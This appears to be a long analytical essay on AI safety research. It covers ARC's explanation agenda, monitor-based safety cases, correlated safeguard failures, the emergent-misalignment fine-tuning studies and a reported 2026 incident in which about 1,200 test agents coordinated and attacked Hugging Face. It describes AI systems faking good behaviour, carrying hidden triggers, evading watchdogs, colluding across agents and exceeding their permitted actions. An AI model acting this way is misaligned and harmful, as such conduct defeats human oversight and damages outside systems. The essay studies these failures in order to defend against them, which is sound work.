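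ARC proposed to separate the two kinds of novelty by checking for the inconsistent evidence that half-finished tampering leaves. If someone removes half the actions from a plan to fake the pictures, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Removing half of an honest defence may lead to a theft, but the cameras will still show the same thing. Matolcsi thinks this idea is clever but gives a counterexample in which the robbers try to fake the pictures and the AI system protects every camera. Removing half of that defence also makes the cameras show different things, so the test would mistake an honest defence for tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution to it.

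He also doubts that the method would catch a system that had been pretending all along. Such a system behaves well in training to gain power later, and it betrays its developers for the same reason. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough, it covers the betrayal too, so the method would not flag it.

Progress has been slower than ARC expected. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from late 2022, listed three challenges: defining explanations formally, finding them, and checking whether a particular case fits an explanation. ARC thought finding explanations was the main risk and expected significant progress on the other two challenges within six months. In 2026, Winer wrote that nobody had turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set that work aside while it first tries to explain why models perform well.

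### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's answers

Matolcsi's main objection is that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. His example in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is that the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history, so anyone explaining the network has to treat this pattern as a brute fact about its training data. But if they may also treat "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, they have explained nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to allow the first assumption and forbid the second.

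A related problem is deciding what to explain first. Suppose a model contains the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing in it connects the two. An algorithm that searches for the deepest explanation might use all its resources rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model responsible for planning deception.

A researcher who had returned to ARC answered both points in 2026, in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC now thinks that it must explain everything that happens in a purely computational system and may accept brute facts only about the data. For example, the rules of chess and the two programs playing determine how much losing a queen hurts a program's chances, so ARC should be able to calculate this more efficiently than by playing many games. A method that prefers simple facts would accept "Obama follows Barack" as a fact about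 the data, but not "This model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also now wants one explanation of everything the network has learned, instead of choosing which behaviours deserve one, and would leave unimportant details to the estimator.

This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised and easier to prove wrong, but it makes the task much larger. ARC must now explain all of a trained network's learned structure, but its best published algorithm works for networks with no learned structure.

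Dependence between conditions is a problem here too. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi imagines an AI system that behaves catastrophically when a message is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If 2 messages in 10,000 have each property and the properties are independent, all three occur together about 8 times in a trillion. But unkind messages may well be untrue more often than others, and because that depends on the people who write them, analysing the model might not reveal it. ARC answered that its estimates need to reflect only what the model itself "knows" about such connections. Matolcsi found this reasonable for detecting a model that is planning something, but not for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because the model need not contain information about how often that occurs.

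Winer's better answer is to learn about the inputs by sampling and reserve mechanistic analysis for the model, because training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, while nature has not been shaped to do so. This argument is convincing when the inputs come from people who want help with homework, but less so when they come from attackers, who look for inputs that the developer's samples do not contain.

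In Matolcsi's hardest case, a model behaves perfectly until somebody shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody knows, and then attempts a coup. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, and testers cannot fake the signal because they don't know the factors either. The right factors would have an astronomically small probability in any realistic set of test inputs, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to notice. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that it would need more sophisticated methods for this case, and he knew of no proposal for such methods.

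He is pessimistic about the programme as a whole but thinks it may produce useful techniques. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. He recalls that his colleagues usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success.

*Returning to ARC* (Paul Christiano, 2026) puts the current estimate at the bottom of that range, with about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that explanations for neural networks are practical to find. He says ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it has tried. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and few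 other projects prepare for that. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Even if explaining AI systems worked, it would not settle what happens when they build their successors. Matolcsi warned that if the system guarding the vault designs another AI to help it, the explanation may have to include the step "the new AI is competent and pursues the goal it was given". That step would be equally true if the guard were faking the pictures. ARC replied that an aligned system may itself be unsure whether its successor is aligned, and that nothing guarantees it will solve the problem. ARC hopes to give automated researchers the same techniques it offers human ones, but whoever builds the next system, human or AI, would have to apply them again.

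## The case that explanation needs other safeguards beside it

Even a complete and accurate explanation of an AI system prevents no harm until somebody acts on it. That person needs time to read it, the authority to stop the system and a reason to use that authority. An explanation may also be incomplete, in which case only a limit on the harm the system can do will help. Some researchers therefore treat explanation as one safeguard among several, and others would rely more on testing a system's results.

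### What an accurate explanation leaves undone

An explanation can arrive too late to prevent harm. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (Reed, Grieman and Early, 2021) describes an imaginary crash, loosely modelled on one involving an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the self-driving car classifies him as a plastic bag with a probability of 0.82. The car processes laser data, which give an object's outline, faster than sonar data, which give its shape. Once it has both, it recognises a person with a probability of 0.91 and begins to brake 0.27 seconds later, but it still hits him. This explanation could help an engineer repair the next version, but nobody could have read it before the crash.

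An AI agent that works for hours leaves people more time to check its explanations, but they have to keep up with it. If it produces 500 explanations an hour and each takes a minute to read, checking them all would take nine people.

Readers who have time to act on an explanation may lack the authority to do so. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets explained that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working, and advised against the launch. Their managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving AI auditors more power than those engineers had. Auditors would keep checking a system's safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, and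 would revoke the system's certification if new evidence undermined the argument. METR, by contrast, could examine Anthropic's data but has no power to order the company to slow down.

People with authority also need a reason to use it. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) suggests strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful. Suppose an accurate explanation shows that a new model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage to other people, and fixing it would cost the company $10 million in delays. If the company pays for none of the damage, it saves money by releasing the model without the fix. Strict liability would make it responsible for the expected damage of $20 million, so waiting would be cheaper.

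Liability is weaker against the worst disasters, because no company can pay more than it owns. A 0.05% chance of a $1 trillion disaster means an expected loss of $500 million. A company worth $10 billion would bear only $5 million of that, which is less than the cost of the delay.

Finally, people may understand a component well and still be unable to stop it from failing. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a brake cable that fails so rarely that it never snaps in testing. If it snaps once in a million journeys and drivers make ten million journeys a day, ten cables will snap every day. Designers can give each wheel its own brake, so the driver can still stop unless all the brakes fail at once.

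### Testing results instead of explaining them

Legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel think regulators have focused too much on explanation. They would put more weight on validation, which means checking that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, before and after release. Validation often takes fewer resources than explanation, and it works on systems that are too complex to explain. A hospital could rely on a diagnostic tool that had proved accurate, even if nobody could say how it reached its diagnoses. Explanations can also mislead people into trusting bad advice.

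Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel sort systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. Few systems are both, and those that are tend to be simple, such as the models that shops use to manage stock. They would allow valid but opaque systems, subject to audits and liability. They would put explainable systems that have not yet passed validation in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with lighter rules. Systems that are neither valid nor explainable are the most dangerous, and Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would ban some of them. A credit-scoring system of this kind, for example, might penalise some groups because its data are biased, and nobody could find out why.

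They do not want validation to become an excuse for secrecy, and they would still require explanations where the burden is reasonable. They do not settle how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing. This gap is serious for self-improving AI because validation results, like forecasts of rare failures, go out of date with each new model.

Reed and colleagues had described another weakness of validation four years earlier. A performance figure summarises past cases, but does not show how the system will decide the next one. It can also measure the wrong thing. If human drivers have 100 accidents, one of them fatal, and self-driving cars have 20 over the same distance, two of them fatal, the cars have 80% fewer accidents but twice as many fatal ones.

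An explanation can help a regulator judge cases that nobody has tested. In Reed and colleagues' example, developers train a car for Canadian roads to recognise moose and bears, and it then encounters a peacock. A regulator who knew that the car brakes for any solid object above a certain size could expect it to brake for the peacock, but if she knew that it brakes only for animals it can identify, she could foresee that it might not. Reed and colleagues argue that when a system's reasoning is close enough to sound human reasoning, a regulator might accept this as adequate assurance about untested situations.

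Grieman and Early give a clearer example in separate work. An image classifier might distinguish tigers from polar bears with 95% accuracy based only on whether the background is grass or snow. Validation would reveal the problem only if the test set contained enough photos of tigers in snow. An explanation showing that the classifier relied on the background would reveal the problem without any such photos.

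This is a good reason to want explanations as well as tests, but explanations are not sufficient. Reed and colleagues concede that explanations are simplified models built from sample cases, which may hold for some types of case and fail for others. Comparing a system's reasoning with human reasoning is also less useful when the system outperforms people. DeepMind's AlphaZero made Go moves that surprised experts and turned out to be good. A regulator who insisted on familiar reasoning would have rejected those moves, but a regulator who allowed unfamiliar reasoning would have needed another way to tell good moves from bad ones.

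### More explanation where the risk is greater

Reed and colleagues warn that demanding a full explanation in advance would often amount to a ban. Grieman and Early propose matching the explanation required to the level of risk. They ask whether people understand the inputs a system will receive and can foresee the consequences of its actions.

| Inputs | Consequences | Example | What regulators would want from an explanation |
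| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well understood | Foreseeable | A program that composes music | Very little, since the worst likely result is bad music |
| Well understood | Hard to foresee | A farm robot that removes weeds | Evidence that it recognises weeds as an expert would, and a search for cases where it would act unexpectedly |
| Poorly understood | Foreseeable | A video recommendation system | Evidence that it avoids known harms for the right reasons and not by luck |
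| Poorly understood | Hard to foresee | A self-driving car | The closest examination, both before release and after any accident |

When consequences are hard to foresee, Grieman and Early would also ask whether the developer tested the system rigorously, and whether it changed or stopped the system quickly enough once harm appeared. An AI system that helps build its successor would belong in the bottom row, because nobody knows beforehand what problems it will meet or what its work will lead to.

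But somebody has to decide whether a system's consequences are foreseeable before any surprise happens. Grieman and Early say that the harms of a recommendation system are easy to identify, yet people still disagree about what such systems do to politics and mental health. A regulator could also put a system in the top row because nobody had thought of how it would cause a disaster. Matching explanation to risk is a sensible way to use limited resources, but it protects best against dangers people already expect.

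### Accepting rare failures and containing them

Clymer and colleagues use "black swan" to mean a rare input that makes an AI system misbehave catastrophically. Many such inputs would count as grey swans in Barth and Schreft's scheme, because developers suspect they exist.

Nobody can show that every system in a large population will always behave well, so Clymer and colleagues aim for fault tolerance, which means arranging the systems so that a catastrophe requires several to fail together. In their example, an AI agent does the work while other models, called watchdogs, check it. Suppose the agent attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, and each of two watchdogs misses 1% of these attempts. If the failures are independent, a dangerous attempt gets past both watchdogs once in ten million tasks. That is still about 100 times in a billion tasks, so a widely used agent would need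 more watchdogs or better ones.

Independent failures have the advantage of giving a warning. If developers release a system in stages, they can see the agent's failure rate rise from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000 and respond before failures begin to coincide. Failures with a common cause may give no warning at all. Clymer and colleagues list five possible causes and suggest how to deal with them:

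- **Similar training.** The watchdogs make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. Developers can train them on different data and measure how often their mistakes coincide.
- **A successful trick.** The agent finds a strategy that fools every watchdog. Developers can have a team of testers look for such strategies first.
- **Jailbreaks.** A user finds an input that makes the agent misbehave and also disables the watchdogs. Developers can stop users from trying again and again until they find one.
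- **Hidden triggers.** Someone has trained the models to misbehave when they see a particular phrase. Developers can filter the training data and guard against malicious staff.
- **Faked good behaviour.** The models behave well until they have a chance to succeed together at something harmful. Some of the arguments that could rule this out would need years of further research on interpretability.

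The argument depends on developers listing every cause that could make the agent and its watchdogs fail together, and showing that each is unlikely. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their own list is probably incomplete, and rate the argument as only moderately strong. It also assumes that use does not differ too much from testing. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that was tested on tasks easy enough for people to grade, and is then asked to make sweeping progress in biotechnology by proposing long protein sequences that nobody can interpret. The unfamiliar task could make the agent behave unexpectedly and also leave the watchdogs unable to detect it.

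### Why safeguards fail together

Two safeguards that each miss 20% of dangerous cases will together miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, if their failures are independent. If they miss exactly the same cases, they will still miss 20% together. In general, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 12%.

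More safeguards do not help much against a danger that defeats all of them. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 dangerous cases are so unfamiliar that every safeguard misses them. Each safeguard also misses 50 of the other 850 cases, independently of the other safeguards, so one safeguard alone misses 200 of the 1,000, or 20%.

| Number of safeguards | Share missed if all failures are independent | Share missed if 150 cases in 1,000 defeat every safeguard |
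| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |

Black swans are likely to be among the 150. People build safeguards against the dangers they know about, so if one safeguard misses a familiar attack, another has a fair chance of catching it. Neither has learned to recognise a danger that nobody has thought of, and the people who interpret the model's internal states are not looking for it either. Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem because the test cases are also dangers that somebody has thought of, so two safeguards can appear independent in every test and still fail together on a novel case.

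*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to current research by comparing seven safety techniques across seven ways they might fail. It points out that combining the techniques would add no protection if they all failed under the same conditions. Counting a company's safeguards is therefore a poor way to judge how safe its systems are without also knowing what would defeat each one.

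People in other fields have learned this through disasters. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) cites the nineteenth-century potato famine, when farmers' dependence on a single crop left them exposed to a single disease. It also cites the financial crash of 2008. Banks had become so interdependent that one shock spread through the whole system, and past data had not revealed the danger because the preceding years were calm. AI could develop a similar weakness if one model helped to build both the next agent and the systems that check it, because a flaw in that model could end up in all of them.

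The best additions are therefore safeguards that work in different ways. Validation can fail because nobody tested the right case, and explanation can fail because the account left out something important, so each may catch problems the other misses. But both depend on somebody recognising the danger. Capping an agent's spending, or running it on a computer with no network connection, limits the damage even if nobody does. Taleb and colleagues argue that when sources of risk are correlated, people should reduce their total exposure. For an AI company, this could mean giving agents fewer permissions.

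### Learning from small failures

In *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems and that developers should use small failures to prepare for large ones. They borrow Taleb's term "antifragile" for something that improves under stress rather than just surviving it. They recommend stress-testing systems repeatedly in simulations or on a small scale, where people can recover from the failures, and continuing to test them after release. Companies could also report newly found weaknesses to a shared database, as software companies already do.

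Jin and Lee build on the model by Lee and colleagues, in which people act on a distorted view of the world. They measure the cost of the distortion with a "robustness gap":

Δ(t) = V(π\*) − V(π†ₜ)

Here π\* is the policy that is actually best, π†ₜ is the policy that looks best to people at time t, and V is the average result of following a policy in the real world. Suppose a company can either earn 100 safely or take an option that earns 110 but has a 1% chance of losing 5,000 instead. If it believes the loss is impossible, it will choose the second option, whose true average is 0.99 × 110 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 58.9. The robustness gap is 100 − 58.9 = 41.1, and it closes only when the company learns that the loss is possible.

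A system is antifragile, on their definition, if the average of the gaps so far falls over time, and fragile if it rises. Gaps of 40, 20 and 10 give running averages of 40, 30 and 23, so the system is antifragile. Gaps of 40, 10 and 20 give averages of 40, 25 and 23, so that system also counts as antifragile, even though its latest gap is twice the one before. A safety team should therefore watch the latest gap as well as the average. It would have to estimate both, because calculating the true gap requires knowing which dangers people have overlooked.

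The claim that black swans are inevitable is stronger than the mathematics behind it supports. Jin and Lee prove that in any world with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a false view of the world that makes a catastrophic policy look best. This shows that people could make such mistakes, but not that they will.

Their practical evidence is better. Researchers have repeatedly discovered attacks that the field had considered impractical, such as tiny changes to an image that cause a model to misclassify it. Users also keep finding ways around the safety training of language models. This record makes further surprises very likely, though most so far have not been catastrophes.

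Jin and Lee regard their approach as an addition to conventional safeguards and acknowledge that designing methods that reliably shrink the gap is an open problem. People cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone, and learning from small failures works only if they have something in common with large ones. It would have worked for the brake cable, but Taleb's turkey had no small failures to learn from, and an AI system that faked good behaviour might not provide any either.

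### Dangers that allow no second attempt

Taleb and colleagues call a loss with no possible recovery "ruin", and argue that people should not treat the risk of ruin like other risks. A gambler can keep playing after losing some money, but not after losing everything. Small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. With a 1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving five centuries is below 1%.

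They therefore defend a precautionary principle, under which nobody should take an action that might cause ruin until its supporters show with near-certainty that it is safe. They argue that weighing harms against benefits does not work here because the harm of ruin lasts forever and is effectively infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit.

This argument suits black swans because nobody has to identify the danger in advance. Taleb and colleagues ask only whether harm could spread through the whole system and be irreversible, which analysts can judge from how closely the system's parts are connected. They would use ordinary risk management for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident stays local, but severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can spread uncontrollably. By the same test, an AI agent that could copy itself to other computers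 would need much stricter treatment than a program on one isolated machine.

However, the arithmetic of ruin depends on the risk not falling. If the yearly risk is 1% for the first decade and halves every decade after that, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. An 18% chance of ruin is still terrible, but far from the certainty that Taleb and colleagues describe. Much depends on whether people can make each generation of AI safer than the last, as Jin and Lee hope to do.

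The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution carries risks of its own. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) considers a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but also deprives them of drugs that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. The principle therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing, and *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) concludes that it "leads in no direction at all".

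By his figures, a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Regulation can also cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates range from one death for every $7 million spent to one for every $50 million. At those rates, the arsenic limit would have caused between four and nearly 30 deaths a year, so it is unclear whether it would even have reduced the total number of deaths.

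Taleb and colleagues can answer these examples, because their principle applies only to ruin, and neither arsenic nor slow drug approval threatens everyone. Their answer fails when both action and inaction might lead to ruin. Someone who believes that advanced AI could prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity can claim that a pause on AI also risks an infinite loss. An infinite loss multiplied by one in ten is the same as an infinite loss multiplied by one in a trillion, so people cannot use the principle to decide which danger is worse. They would have to compare the probabilities, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

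A narrower rule would apply only to steps that people cannot reverse. A company that releases a model's weights cannot get them back once people have downloaded them, whereas a government that pauses AI development can lift the pause a year later, usually having lost a year of benefits. Sunstein accepts weaker forms of precaution, under which regulators may act against serious or irreversible harm without waiting for proof. Such precaution could justify stricter conditions on releasing weights without forbidding everything else that carries a risk.

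## Whether a system's parts show how the whole will behave

Most checks proposed so far examine one part of a system at a time. A watchdog reviews one agent's work, and a circuit trace covers one prompt. Such checks can miss a danger that arises only when the parts act together. Long before neural networks could write code, scientists argued about how well people can foresee such effects.

### More is different

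In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", published in *Science*, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything in nature obeys a few fundamental laws but denied that anyone could work out the rest of the universe from those laws. He argued that new properties appear at each larger scale and need research of their own, so a chemist who knows every molecule in a cell still has to study cells.

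Philosophers call such properties emergent and distinguish two kinds. With weak emergence, someone with unlimited time could derive the behaviour of the whole from the parts, but it surprises people in practice. With strong emergence, nobody could derive it even from complete knowledge of the parts. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, and many of his colleagues doubt that any exist.

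The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, shows the range of behaviour that weak emergence can cover. On a grid of cells, a live cell survives each step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five cells changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down, which people learned by running it. Another five-cell pattern, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Anyone who knows this can work out that after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 squares along the diagonal, if nothing gets in its way.

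Both patterns are weakly emergent, but only the glider's behaviour can be predicted without simulating every step. Researchers who want to foresee AI behaviour by explaining it are assuming that dangerous behaviour can be predicted in a similar way.

The argument that AI will do unforeseen harm requires only weak emergence. A neural network's output follows from its weights and input by ordinary arithmetic, so someone could in principle derive everything it does. But this does not help prevent harm if the only way to derive a harmful action is to run the system and let it act. (The undecidability theorems also concern programs in which every step follows from the one before.) If AI behaviour were strongly emergent, studying a model's internals would be hopeless. Since it isn't, whether such study can prevent harm depends on how often there is a way to predict harmful actions without running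 the system, and whether people find it in time.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". On tasks such as multi-step reasoning, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better.

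Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump might come from how researchers score models. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets credit with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
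| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A researcher who looked only at the right-hand column would see values near zero and then a sudden jump. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would have about a 9% chance of getting at least one right, so it would probably score zero, although it already gets half the tokens right. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, finer measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token, improve smoothly and predictably with scale.

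This is a good objection to the claim that nobody could have predicted the jumps, but the jumps can still do harm. Many dangerous tasks fail if any single step fails. In a ten-step break-in of this kind, an agent that improves from 80% to 90% reliability per step succeeds about three times as often. Someone who tracked the agent's reliability on single steps could predict this increase if they knew which steps the task involved.

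Some jumps in performance also remain under better measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, at successive points in training. It counted correct answers, but also used the probability a model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all the probabilities. With four choices, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it raises the right answer to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, its score falls to 0.48, while a count of correct answers would show only that it got the question right.

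If learning were gradual, the finer measures should therefore have improved first. Instead, all three began to improve at the same point, when the model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting ordinary text) fell below a certain level. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so once developers have found the threshold in one model, they can estimate when others will reach it, but the first crossing may still surprise them.

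*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that the answer depends on both the mathematical form of the measure and what counts as mastering the task. For safety, the label matters less than whether somebody was recording the finer measure before the jump. People can do this only for abilities they have thought to test, and nobody had thought to test for the behaviour that appeared in the best-known case of emergent misbehaviour.

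### A model trained on flawed code

Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, was studying how well language models can describe themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. Theirs contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that had an unlabelled security flaw.

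The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code, it answered 15 out of 100, and when they asked about its alignment with human values, it answered 40. That second answer prompted them to try harmless questions unrelated to code. The model replied that AI should enslave humans, and it advised someone who was tired of her husband to poison him. Betley called the discovery "a totally accidental finding".

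The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of such questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o almost never did so before the fine-tuning. Other researchers later reached 40% by fine-tuning models on bad medical or financial advice. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment and varied the training to find its cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes most of these variations.

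| What the researchers changed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The answers contained secure code | No misalignment |
| The users asked for insecure code for educational purposes | No misalignment |
| The dataset had 500 different examples instead of 6,000 | Little misalignment |
| The answers contained flaws only when a trigger appeared in the request | Misalignment only when the trigger appeared |
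| They trained the model to accept harmful requests instead | It accepted more harmful requests, but gave far fewer malicious answers to harmless questions |

The educational version is the most informative because the code in the answers was identical in both datasets. Checking the 6,000 answers one by one would have revealed the same flaws in each, but only one dataset made the model malicious. The effect depended on how the code related to the request, since giving flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it suggests carelessness or ill will.

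The team also recorded what experts expected, which is rare. Before publishing, it described various possible results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. According to The Decoder, the researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are better evidence than anyone's later memory of having expected the results. However, the survey measured surprise rather than probabilities, and the experts did not have access to the model.

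The behaviour was easy to find once somebody asked the right questions. If 5.9% of answers are misaligned, a sample of 50 would include at least one misaligned answer about 95% of the time. But few people would test a coding assistant by asking its opinion of dictators. The version with a trigger would be much harder to catch, like Hilton's model, which is triggered by the year 2032.

### The persona explanation

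Four months later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active on their test questions. They then amplified each one in the original model to see which made it misbehave, and selected the ten with the strongest effect.

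The most important feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", is normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues think that models learn many characters from their training text, including villains. Training on flawed answers tends to make a villain more prominent, because that is one way to produce such answers. The villain's views on crime and dictators then also appear in answers to unrelated questions.

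Two other findings support this account. Reinforcement learning produced the same effect, even though it gives a model only a score for each answer. That is too little information to teach a whole personality, so the personality was probably already in the model. Some of the misaligned reasoning models also wrote in their chains of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" or another character unlike ChatGPT.

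The explanation also helped the team detect misalignment. Among the models they examined, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned. They also trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. The model began to fail the misalignment test when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. But the feature was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the model's misalignment score was still zero.

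This could serve as an early warning, though it is hard to know how a developer should respond. A model trained on 5% bad data passed the test, so a warning about it might be a false alarm. In another experiment, the feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also passed the main test, with a score of zero, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive, so the warning was clearly justified.

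The misalignment was easy to repair. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, although that model wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The explanation helped less with repair than with detection, because anyone could have tried retraining the model on good examples without it.

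Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and found the features using questions that reliably produced it. When they looked only at the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most, so an auditor who did not know what was wrong would have had a manageable list to read. But the team had no comparable method for showing which of the 100 caused harm.

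### Whether the explanation could have come first

If the harmful persona was in the model from the start, someone might have found it before the fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model. Nadaf ran each answer through the model twice, once after an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once after an instruction that the speaker was careful. Because the answer's wording was the same both times, any difference in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker.

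These differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, overlapping 657 times as much as random directions would. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

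This is good evidence that the structure existed beforehand and that the misalignment depended on it. Removing the directions has a serious drawback as a safeguard, because it also stopped the model from learning the task it was being trained on. The results come from only one researcher and one model.

Nadaf's attempt at a forecast was less successful. Nadaf could predict fairly well from the first step of training how far the model would later shift towards a misaligned answer on each question, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. But the forecast mostly picked out questions where any training would easily shift the answer. It did not identify which dataset was more dangerous, as judged by the models' actual answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the supposedly harmless educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the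 time.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The activations explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores, but predicting the scores on some questions required the fine-tuned model's scores on others. The choice of training data also mattered, so nobody could work out the result from the original model alone.

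All this research began after Betley and colleagues had announced what to look for. Nadaf studied the model before fine-tuning it, but already knew that fine-tuning could bring out a hidden character. The tools for finding such characters existed by 2024, so an explanation could probably have come first if somebody had asked what else flawed code might teach a model. This is the strongest evidence I know of, and it is far from showing that anyone would have asked.

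### Twelve hundred agents

Studying one model thoroughly may not reveal what many copies of it will do together. The 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident could form about 720,000 pairs, and testing agents one at a time covers none of them.

Forecasts that treat each run as independent are also less reliable when agents interact, because a rare action by a few agents can change the situation for all the rest. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would leave a message where other agents can find it. In a test of 100 agents, this would probably never happen. Among 20,000 agents, about 20 would do it, and every other agent could then read their messages.

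On 8 July OpenAI began a new round of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with tens of thousands of agents. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work in isolation. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the research group Redwood Research, reports that one agent set up a message board on a shared internal service, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

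The agents influenced each other a great deal. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and over 90% of them soon joined in. One agent coordinated much of the work and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because its task did not permit harm to outside systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated the message as authorisation and carried on. A test of that agent by itself might have recorded only the refusal. Some other agents refused throughout, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

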